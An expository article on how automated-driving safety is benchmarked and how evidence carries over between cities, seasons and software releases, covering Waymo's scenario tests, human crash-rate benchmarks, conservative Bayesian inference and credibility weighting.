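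A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury exceeds a limit, and this limit varies too. It is 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles and 10 per cent for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For child pedestrians it is 1.5 per cent, because the injury model doesn't account for age and children face a higher risk.

Assessing each group separately guards against shifts of risk between road users, which a good average can hide. For example, an ADS that hit fewer vehicles than NIEON but more pedestrians could pass on a pooled score. It would fail under Waymo's rule. Koopman and Widen cite such shifts as one reason net risk is not a sufficient test (*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, 2024).

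Kusano and colleagues add that a benchmark for a group of related scenarios uses better data and is more informative about actual performance than one overall target. But they don't require the ADS to beat NIEON in every scenario, partly because NIEON is always assigned the best of its three manoeuvres. Grouping is a compromise between these two approaches, and it still averages results within each group. Good results for left turns could offset bad ones for vehicles driving straight across, so the choice of groups matters as much as the choice of slices.

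The scenarios also have to be the right difficulty. If NIEON avoids every collision in a group, or none, the group is little help in judging whether the ADS is better or worse. Waymo's engineers therefore vary NIEON's response time and check statistically whether its collision rate changes. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to that group. The engineers don't weight scenarios by how often each one occurs on the road, so a developer can't use the share of tests that end in a collision as a failure probability in the risk budget.

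For San Francisco and Phoenix, the engineers ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48 per cent of which involved pedestrians or cyclists. They added situations that their earlier suburban tests had covered poorly, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd or a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crossing. The ADS met the criteria for collisions and serious injuries. When the engineers repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision scores rarely changed by more than 1.5 per cent of the scenarios in a group.

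The published result is only a pass, without scores for the 35 groups, so outsiders can't tell how narrow the margins were. A review of 419 simulated collisions from road testing also found that the scenario library had not covered 106 of them, about a quarter. Many of these involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unusual ways. The engineers added the missing scenarios, but this shows how much a pass depends on which scenario families the library includes.

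A change in score can be hard to interpret. In one group of scenarios, with pedestrians crossing ahead, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked early and hard instead of passing close by. The new release still met the criterion, and Waymo considered its behaviour more cautious. The change in driving also affected when NIEON, the benchmark, began its own manoeuvre, so the benchmark differed between the two releases.

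This account dates from 2022, before Waymo opened motorway trips to passengers. Those trips bring conflicts at much higher speeds. Kusano and colleagues said that Waymo was continually tightening its targets for both broad groups, so the 2022 benchmarks are probably no longer in use.

### When the number can be reused

Under a risk budget, two families can have the same failure limit if they have the same share of the budget and the same product of exposure and harm. Suppose a cyclist swerves into the vehicle's lane once every 5,000 kilometres, and one failure in ten causes a serious injury. The product is 0.0002 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for visible pedestrians, so the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ applies to both. But if encounters with cyclists later double, only the cyclist limit has to be halved. Reuse is more reliable when both exposure and harm are similar, and the safety case should record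 how the developer derived the limit.

If the criterion is a comparison with human drivers, a threshold carries over only if the families are also similarly difficult for humans. Suppose careful drivers fail in one of 10,000 encounters with visible pedestrians but in one of 500 with hidden ones. Human parity would then allow a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻³ for hidden pedestrians, forty times the limit from the risk budget. An ADS could match careful drivers in this family and still create twelve times the risk budgeted for the whole vehicle. A developer who has to meet both criteria must either use the stricter limit or make the vehicle drive more slowly past parked cars so that failures do less harm.

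Human performance can also differ between types of vehicle. Researchers fitted NIEON's response times to drivers of passenger cars, and Kusano and colleagues say that heavy trucks would need further analysis, perhaps with different values for braking and steering.

Whether two scenario families have similar causes of failure matters when the developer turns a family's limit into requirements on components. A camera and a lidar can each detect some visible pedestrians that the other misses, but a parked van hides a pedestrian from both, so the benefit of redundancy calculated for visible pedestrians doesn't carry over. Better detection may also help less than a lower speed when a pedestrian is hidden, because even a perfect detector can't detect someone who isn't yet in the sensors' view.

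The principle of matching a careful driver is easier to reuse than a specific threshold, because developers can recalculate the threshold for each scenario family. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed guidance for the new UN regulation on automated driving also treats the careful driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator".

Even the principle of matching a careful driver can be too lenient for some scenario families. A careful driver can't see a pedestrian in the dark beyond the headlights, but a lidar may detect one. Regulation No. 157 acknowledges that an ADS may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not. One of the JRC's concerns in 2020 was that the attentive-driver approach didn't require the additional safety that modern technology could provide.

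## How does a human benchmark change from one place to another?

The human benchmark for an ADS is the crash rate of human drivers, which differs from city to city. On San Francisco's ordinary streets, human-driven cars are in injury crashes about three times as often per mile as in Phoenix. A developer who moves from one city to the other can still require the ADS to match human drivers, but needs a new benchmark.

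### Building the benchmark

A benchmark is a number of crashed vehicles divided by the distance driven. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, built one for each of three American counties where driverless taxis operate. All of them work for Waymo, but they used public data, so others can repeat the calculation:

1. They counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. A taxi fleet counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so the human figure has to count every vehicle too. Several earlier studies missed this and made human drivers look much safer than they are.
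2. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which are all roads except freeways (motorways), because the taxis drove only there. Leaving out freeways raised the human rate by 10 per cent in Phoenix and 33 per cent in San Francisco.
3. They calculated separate rates for outcomes of different severity. An operator had to report any contact that caused damage, whereas a human driver in California has to report damage only above $1,000.
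4. They corrected for unreported crashes. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of non-fatal injury crashes, so 100 reported crashes stand for about 147.

The results for 2022, in crashed vehicles per million miles, were:

| Outcome | United States | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported | 4.10 | 4.31 | 3.39 | 5.86 |
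| Any injury, corrected | 1.76 | 1.81 | 2.26 | 5.82 |
| Airbag deployed | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Death | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

The gap between the human benchmarks for San Francisco and Phoenix depends on the outcome measured. San Francisco's rate is 3.2 times as high as Phoenix's for injuries but only 1.4 times as high for airbag deployments. San Francisco's figure for deaths is based on just 34 vehicles.

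When minor crashes are counted, it is uncertain even which city has the higher crash rate. If 60 per cent of damage-only crashes go unreported, as NHTSA estimates, the rate for all crashes is higher in San Francisco (10.5) than in Phoenix (9.4). A study that recorded drivers with cameras and sensors estimated the unreported share at 84 per cent, which would make the rate lower in San Francisco (17.6) than in Phoenix (21.0). Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing more severe outcomes, which are more often reported. But a local study found that San Francisco police had no report for 28 to 39 per cent of severely injured people, depending on how they were travelling.

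Because such choices can change the result, researchers from universities, insurers and developers agreed on the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out its 15 recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results. Under the checklist, researchers should match the crash and mileage data of the two groups, state the statistical uncertainty and describe the deployment they studied. If they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or make the assumption less favourable to the ADS. They should also be cautious about inferring a low rate of severe crashes from a good record on minor ones.

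### Where and when the fleet drives

A county average can still be the wrong comparison, because taxis may split their driving between areas differently from other drivers. Suppose human drivers crash 3 times per million miles in a city's suburbs and 10 times in its centre, and drive 80 per cent of their miles in the suburbs and the rest in the centre. Their average is 4.4 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that drives half its miles in the centre and half in the suburbs should be compared with a human rate of 6.5.

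Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, made this adjustment for Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated

B = Σ mₛ · λₛ / Σ mₛ,

where λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s and mₛ the distance that Waymo drove there. With 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024, the benchmark for police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 in San Francisco and from 4.31 to 4.91 in Phoenix. For injury crashes, the increase was 38 per cent in San Francisco, 34 per cent in Los Angeles and 19 per cent in Phoenix. The benchmark for serious injuries rose by 47 per cent in San Francisco but hardly changed in Los Angeles.

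Time of day mattered less. Waymo drove 40 per cent of its San Francisco miles between 6.30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24 per cent for all traffic in 2016. Adjusting for this alone raised the benchmark by 5 per cent for injuries and 16 per cent for airbag deployments. Multiplying the two adjustments could be misleading, because the busiest places at night may not be the busiest by day.

The right benchmark also changes as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so adjusting the benchmark for where the cars drove lowered the human crash rate. The same adjustment began to raise the rate after the service expanded towards the north-east of the city. Two software releases in the same city may therefore need different benchmarks.

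The reasoning behind the adjustment is sound, although some suspicion is natural because Waymo's own staff designed it and it usually makes human drivers look worse. In the early San Francisco data, it worked against the company. Each cell still mixes busy and quiet streets, which is a weakness. To check the calculation, outsiders would also need to know how far Waymo drove in each cell.

### One crash rate, two cities

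Suppose an ADS is in 2.0 injury crashes per million miles, and its fleet uses the same streets as Waymo's did. Its result depends on the city and on the adjustment:

| | San Francisco | Phoenix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| County benchmark | 5.82 | 1.81 |
| ADS compared with it | 66% lower | 10% higher |
| Benchmark adjusted for location | 8.03 | 2.15 |
| ADS compared with it | 75% lower | 7% lower |

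In San Francisco, the ADS is clearly safer than human drivers by either measure. In Phoenix, whether it passes depends on the adjustment. Resolving this through more driving would be slow. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that, at the average American injury rate, reliably detecting a 25 per cent improvement takes about 66 million miles, and detecting a 7 per cent improvement would take more than ten times as many.

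### Waymo's record

Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with its human benchmarks, it had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, regardless of fault. In June, Waymo (2026) published almost the same percentages for 220 million miles.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Given chance variation in a count of 185, the reduction could be anywhere from 79 to 85 per cent. Waymo's rate is about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, some 60 per cent below even the unadjusted Phoenix benchmark for 2022. Waymo would therefore probably appear safer than human drivers whichever benchmark was used, though the size of the difference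 would vary.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers read the descriptions of incidents that operators had reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 per cent lower, and chance variation in the 64 crashes gives a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. Waymo's vehicles hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

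Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers differs greatly between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the overall rate.

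Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. The 2022 police records support this. In San Francisco, 68 per cent of crashed vehicles were in injury crashes, compared with 46 per cent in Los Angeles and 29 per cent in Phoenix. Californian police forces do not have to send damage-only crashes to the state database, and San Francisco's records probably lack many of them. That would make the human crash rate there look too low and Waymo's advantage too small.

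The IIHS study has other limits. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree. The researchers did not match the human data to the times or neighbourhoods in which Waymo drove. Their overall human rate divides all crashes by all miles in the four areas, so it weights each area by how much people drive there, not by how much Waymo does. Waymo was the only operator for which they could calculate a rate, because the others don't publish enough mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a study with good mileage data supports conclusions only about the conditions it matched.

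Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites an earlier analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Both injury figures are very uncertain because Waymo had only two injury claims.

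None of this is strong evidence about deaths. At the average American rate for surface streets, human drivers would be in about five fatal crashes in 270 million miles. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that showing a 50 per cent reduction in fatal crashes would take about 1.5 billion miles. Streetsblog points out that crash rates also leave out other problems, such as robotaxis that block ambulances or bicycle lanes.

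### A new benchmark for freeways

Waymo and others could not use the existing benchmarks when they prepared to carry passengers on freeways, because those benchmarks covered surface streets or all roads together, and freeways have few pedestrians and no junctions with cross traffic. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) therefore used 2023 data to calculate separate freeway crash rates for five urban areas in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. They had to sort crashes by road name and location, since a road such as US Route 101 is a freeway in some places and an ordinary street in others.

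Injury crashes were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets as on freeways. An ADS that matched human drivers on freeways would therefore appear to have 41 to 64 per cent fewer injury crashes if its developer used the surface-street benchmark.

Human fatal crash rates on freeways also vary by city. Human drivers were in 14 fatal crashes per billion freeway miles in Atlanta and 5 in Phoenix. An ADS with a rate of 14 would match human drivers in Atlanta but have almost three times the human rate in Phoenix.

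Freeway tests take longer because crash rates are lower there. Even if an ADS had 75 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, it would need to drive 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles to show a difference. Minor crashes are a poor substitute for fatal ones in these tests because crashes with pedestrians make up at most 1 per cent of police-reported freeway crashes but 9 to 21 per cent of fatal ones. An ADS could drive tens of millions of freeway miles without hitting a pedestrian and still be worse than a human driver at avoiding them.

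### Rescaling by a single factor

Road engineers have long had a similar problem with models that predict crashes from a road's traffic and layout. A model fitted in one state may predict too many or too few crashes in another. The usual remedy is to multiply its predictions by a calibration factor,

C = observed crashes / predicted crashes.

If the model predicts 200 crashes a year on a sample of local roads and the police record 260, C is 1.3. Multiplying the predictions by C makes their total match the police count for the sample, but they may still be wrong for some kinds of road or crash.

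Scaling Phoenix's crash rates by a single factor predicts San Francisco's rate of airbag crashes, but not its rates of crashes that injure or kill people. San Francisco's rate of police-reported crashes is 1.36 times that of Phoenix. Multiplying the other Phoenix rates by 1.36 predicts 1.79 airbag crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is exactly the observed rate, though the match may be partly luck because San Francisco's police-reported rate is probably too low. The same factor predicts only 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 5.8 observed, and 0.14 crashes with serious injury or death, less than half the observed rate. A single factor would work better on freeways, where Atlanta's rate is 2.9 times that of Phoenix for airbag deployments, 2.8 times for deaths and almost 3.5 times for injuries.

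A developer should therefore calibrate each outcome separately where there are enough local crashes. With only a few crashes, the calibration factor is unreliable. When local data are scarce, insurers combine local experience with an average over all places, much as a hierarchical model does for slices with little data. When Jang applied this method to Waymo's crashes in four metropolitan areas, each area's own record received only 12 to 46 per cent of the weight.

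### More harm where people drive worse

A criterion that compares an ADS with local drivers allows more crashes where those drivers crash more. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 largest American urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A fleet that only matched local drivers could therefore be in 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets in Memphis as in Boston.

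Using careful drivers as the standard doesn't remove this difference. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate, in their freeway study, that sober, rested and attentive drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. If that holds in both cities, both benchmarks fall by a third and the ratio between them stays the same. (Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles would still be well below a careful-driver benchmark of 1.2 for Phoenix.)

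One alternative is a minimum level of safety that every ADS must meet everywhere. Suppose human drivers are in 10 fatal crashes per billion miles in Boston and 84 in Memphis, and a regulator sets a limit of 20 for ADS fleets in every city. A fleet with a rate of 80 could not operate in Memphis, even though it would be slightly safer than the human drivers there. This seems fair to pedestrians in Memphis, who have as much claim to protection as those in Boston. It also removes an incentive for developers to take their weakest systems to the most dangerous cities, where a benchmark based on local drivers is easiest to meet. The limit also stays the same if human drivers get worse.

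But the same ceiling would exclude a Memphis fleet with a rate of 40. If that fleet replaced a billion miles of human driving, there would be 44 fewer fatal crash involvements, so refusing it could lead to more deaths where human driving is most dangerous. The fleet's rate also depends partly on factors its developer can't control, such as wide roads without crossings and speeding drivers who hit its vehicles, so an identical ADS would probably have a higher rate in Memphis than in Boston. For less severe outcomes, a fixed ceiling would also be easier to meet wherever the police record fewer crashes.

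Neither a ceiling on the overall crash rate nor a comparison with local drivers therefore seems precise enough to be the only test. A fixed minimum standard makes more sense for behaviour the ADS largely controls, such as stopping at red lights or braking for a pedestrian in plain view. The EU's scenario tests already work this way, since the required braking doesn't depend on how well local people drive. For the overall rate, a regulator could keep the local comparison but also require the developer to make any further reduction that is reasonably practicable. The fleet with a rate of 40 could then start operating in Memphis, while the developer of one with a rate of 80 would first have to fix whatever it reasonably could.

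## How much does evidence from one programme count in the next?

Once a developer has a threshold for a new city, it must still show that the vehicle meets that threshold, and it would like to count driving it has already done elsewhere. In the crossing example, the developer recorded 30,000 failure-free encounters in the first city and needs 60,000 for the second.

Counting every old encounter is the simplest approach and leaves 30,000 to collect, but it is too lenient if the second city is harder. Suppose the vehicle's failure rate there is exactly the threshold of one in 20,000 encounters. It would complete 30,000 encounters without a failure 22 per cent of the time, although the test should pass such a vehicle only 5 per cent of the time.

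The other simple answer is to start again from zero. A vehicle with a long clean record then gets no more credit than one that has never left the test track. Starting again is also impractical for evidence on deaths and serious injuries, because no developer can repeat hundreds of millions of kilometres in every city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) observes that existing practice often takes one of these two positions, and proposes using conservative Bayesian inference to give old evidence partial weight.

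### Reasoning from the worst case

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses their beliefs about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which hardly anyone can fully justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then calculates their confidence under the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs. Any other prior that fits would give at least as much confidence.

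Zhao and colleagues work through an example with a single city. American drivers had 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile in 2013, and a company wants its vehicle to be a hundred times safer. Before any road test, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the company has succeeded, perhaps because the vehicle has a simple, thoroughly verified backup system. The assessor has no view on how bad the vehicle is if the company has failed. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the human rate, where the vehicle is too dangerous but hard to catch. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers is

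C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where θ is the initial confidence of 0.9, ε the company's goal and p the human rate. C reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million for the standard test. But an assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the design needs 476 million miles. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, so the safety case has to justify it.

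The least favourable prior also depends on what is being measured. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the worst case for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can give an optimistic answer for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for a third measure, the probability that the software will keep operating without failure.

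### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her co-authors consider a vehicle that has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The software stays the same. The assessor holds three beliefs:

- With 80 per cent confidence, the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- With 80 per cent confidence, it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
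- With 90 per cent confidence, it is no more likely to fail in a summer scenario than in a winter one.

The target claim is less strict, at most 1 failure in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence in that claim is 84.4 per cent without winter evidence and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, by the paper's estimate.

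A simple prior that fits all three beliefs shows why the winter evidence helps so little. It allows three possibilities, whose probabilities (in per cent) change as clean winter scenarios accumulate:

| Possibility | Before driving | After 1,000 winter scenarios | After a very large number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe in both seasons (1 failure in 10,000) | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Unsafe in both (just over 1 in 1,000) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
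| Unsafe in summer only (just over 1 in 10,000 in winter) | 10 | 11 | 11 |

Winter driving can rule out a vehicle that is unsafe in both seasons. It can't distinguish a vehicle that is safe all year from one that is unsafe only in summer, because the two perform almost equally well in winter. Confidence therefore levels off at 89 per cent, and only summer driving can raise it further.

The published figures seem slightly too high. With 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 82.7 per cent without winter evidence and 87.2 per cent with 1,000 winter scenarios. Both published figures are higher than these, but a worst-case confidence can't be higher than the confidence from a prior that fits the stated beliefs. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 is best treated as a rough illustration.

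When failures are very rare, the remaining doubt can add millions of test miles. In a second example from Zhao and colleagues, the vehicle has driven the 69 million clean miles required in City A and moves to City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the vehicle, no further miles are needed. With 99 per cent confidence, the vehicle needs about 19 million more, and with 80 per cent, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than City A's requirement because the assessor had a direct belief about the vehicle's safety in City A, but only a comparison for City B. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her co-authors avoid relying on a comparison alone by stating a direct belief about each season.

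A very good record in City A can even increase the mileage required in City B. With 80 per cent confidence in the comparison, Zhao and colleagues' formula would raise City B's requirement to about 260 million miles after 10 billion clean miles in City A. Even a vehicle that met the company's goal would cause about one death in 10 billion miles. A perfect record over that distance therefore suggests City A is exceptionally safe for this vehicle, which makes it more plausible that City B is worse.

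### Why better weather may not mean fewer failures

The winter example depends on the 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. Adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. Those shares suggest that summer is no worse, but the 90 per cent figure was not calculated from them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and her co-authors hope to derive it in future work by comparing the two sets of scenarios.

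Such a comparison would still leave out how often the vehicle fails in each kind of scenario. Suppose it fails in 20 of every 100,000 adverse scenarios and 5 of every 100,000 ordinary ones, which gives an overall rate of 7.1 in winter and 6.4 in summer. But summer also brings low evening sun, crowds outside cafés and children on scooters, and the detector's training data may include few of these. If the failure rate in ordinary scenarios rises from 5 to 6 in summer, the overall summer rate becomes 7.3, which is higher than the winter rate despite the better weather.

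Some evidence suggests that weather is a poor guide to where a learned model performs badly. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested a model trained in Boston on Singapore scenes in which road users interact closely. With the original images, 1.15 per cent of the model's planned paths led to a collision. Artificial snow raised the rate to 1.40 per cent, but artificial fog lowered it to 0.51 per cent. These scenes make up less than 5 per cent of the Singapore test data, so the result doesn't establish that fog makes the model safer. It does show that an assessor can't assume which conditions are adverse for a learned component. A developer could get better evidence by measuring failure rates in the kinds of scene that become more common after the move.

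### After a software change

The same mathematics applies when the city stays the same and the software changes. In that case, the assessor's third belief is that the new release is no worse than the old one. *Arguing Safety of an Improved Autonomous Vehicle from Safe Operation Before the Change* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that evidence from before a change is especially valuable for automated vehicles because they change often, need extremely low accident rates and rely on machine learning, which undermines conventional verification.

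The belief has a long history in other industries. It resembles the railways' GAMAB principle, and American regulators give simplified approval to medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) were the first to work out formally what an assessor can claim from such a belief. Their main example is a nuclear plant's protection system.

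Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. After 1,000 tests of the new system without a failure, its worst-case expected failure probability is 0.00104. After 10,000 it is 0.001, and further testing cannot bring it below that. The assessor has expressed no belief that either system is better than 1 in 1,000, so the worst case still allows for a new system that fails that often.

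An assessor can remove this floor by allowing that the old system may have no faults at all. If the assessor gives that a probability of 50 per cent, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.000037. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but nobody can plausibly claim it for a pedestrian detector. A developer of learned components would instead have to justify a belief in a much lower failure rate.

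Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what an assessor knows about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, the true worst case is nearly three times the figure given by this seemingly cautious shortcut. This happens because an improvement can turn a very bad system, which tests would soon expose, into a moderately bad one that passes them.

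For a retrained detector, engineers can support the "no worse" belief by replaying the same recordings through both versions. Suppose the old version misses 40 pedestrians in 100,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 25, with 15 missed by both. Of the 35 encounters in which only one version failed, the old version failed in 25 and the new one in 10. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new version would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The result applies only to encounters like those recorded, and a new version may have new weaknesses elsewhere. Replay also works less well for planning software, for the same reason as for end-to-end models.

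### What the records leave out

The usefulness of old evidence also depends on how well it was recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows the vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, and a log may record that it failed without recording which kind of failure occurred.

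This missing detail makes no difference to the result as long as there are no failures, but it can matter a great deal after a single one. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before it fails once. An assessor who accounts for the two types of failure then needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores the types. No amount of further evidence is enough if the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor practically never fails in one of the two ways, because in the worst case the observed failure is of a kind that only a bad monitor would produce.

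An assessor who doesn't know the failure types can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion even when carefully applying a worst-case method. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and using the lowest.

Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers must work out what would have happened without braking. Successive decisions are also rarely independent, so a long clean run may only reflect an hour of easy traffic. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first with the number of clean decisions but eventually falls towards zero. They add that their results apply only between major software updates or changes of environment, unless the model accounts for the change.

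The developer needs still more detail when moving to another city. To work out how the old results apply to a rainier city, for example, it has to know which of the old encounters took place in rain.

### Weighting each city's own record

The insurers' method of mixing a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities uses this formula:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, with Z = w / (w + K).

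Z is the credibility weight, w is the distance driven in the city, and K is the random variation within cities divided by the real variation between them. A city's own record therefore counts for more when it covers more distance or when the real differences between cities are larger.

Jang applied this to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the US road safety agency from June 2025 to April 2026, with these results in crashes per million miles:

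| City | Crashes | Million miles (estimated) | Own rate | Weight Z | Combined rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The average rate is 5.59. The weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record gets half the weight only after the fleet has driven that distance there. These rates cover every reported crash, so they are not comparable with Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

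The mileage is uncertain too. Jang estimated a total of 116 million miles from Waymo's published milestones and divided it among cities by their share of all driving up to the end of 2025. This probably underestimates recent driving in Austin, where Waymo had driven little before 2025, and so makes Austin's crash rate look too high.

The combined rate is a sensible best estimate for an insurer, whose errors in different cities partly cancel out. It is less suitable for a safety case. Austin's rate falls from 10.15 to 6.12 mainly because the other cities did better, and the lower figure may be too low if Austin's streets really are harder for the vehicle. A developer could use the combined rate to plan a launch, but should still investigate a poor local record.

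A new city has no record, so its weight is zero and its estimate is the average. Jang tried to improve on this by giving more weight to similar cities. A neural network learned to compare small areas by their roads, population, land use and human crash history, and these comparisons yield a similarity between cities from 0 to 1. Boston, for example, has a similarity of 0.87 to San Francisco.

The similarity measure has not yet proved useful. Phoenix and Austin have the highest similarity of the four cities with data, 0.91, but their estimated crash rates differ by a factor of 3.5. San Francisco and Los Angeles have a similarity of only 0.54 and almost the same rate. Jang also left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Allowing rates to differ between cities worked far better than assuming one common rate, but accounting for similarity did not improve the predictions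 further.

Four cities may be too few to tell whether the learned measure of similarity is better than a simpler one. Jang simulated cities that followed the learned measure and found that about twelve would be needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting its advantage. Because the simulations assumed that the learned measure was right, they are not evidence that it is.

The forecasts for new cities are correspondingly imprecise. For Boston, Jang's model predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 8.28. That estimate is far below San Francisco's actual rate of 6.98, probably because the forecast doesn't assume the software version that had done most of the driving.

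### Moving a learned driving model

Crash records show how a commercial fleet performs after its developer has prepared it for each city. Researchers can also move a model without any preparation. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They compared the model's planned paths with recordings of human driving:

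| Test area | Average distance from the human driver's path | Planned paths with a collision | Collisions after adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The model clearly does worse in Singapore, and its results differ by a factor of five between districts within the city. A developer who tested only in Queenstown would have greatly overestimated the model's performance in Holland Village.

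These percentages are the share of planned paths that would have hit something in the recording, not crash rates. At each moment the model plans a path for the next three seconds, but the car continues as the human drove it. The model therefore gets no chance to correct a bad plan, its mistakes don't affect what happens next, and other road users don't react to the planned path. If a car made two plans a second and every planned collision were real, a rate of 0.51 per cent would mean a crash about every 100 seconds. The comparison between cities is more informative than the rates themselves, though even a ratio of 50 to 1 is imprecise when the Boston figure is so close to zero.

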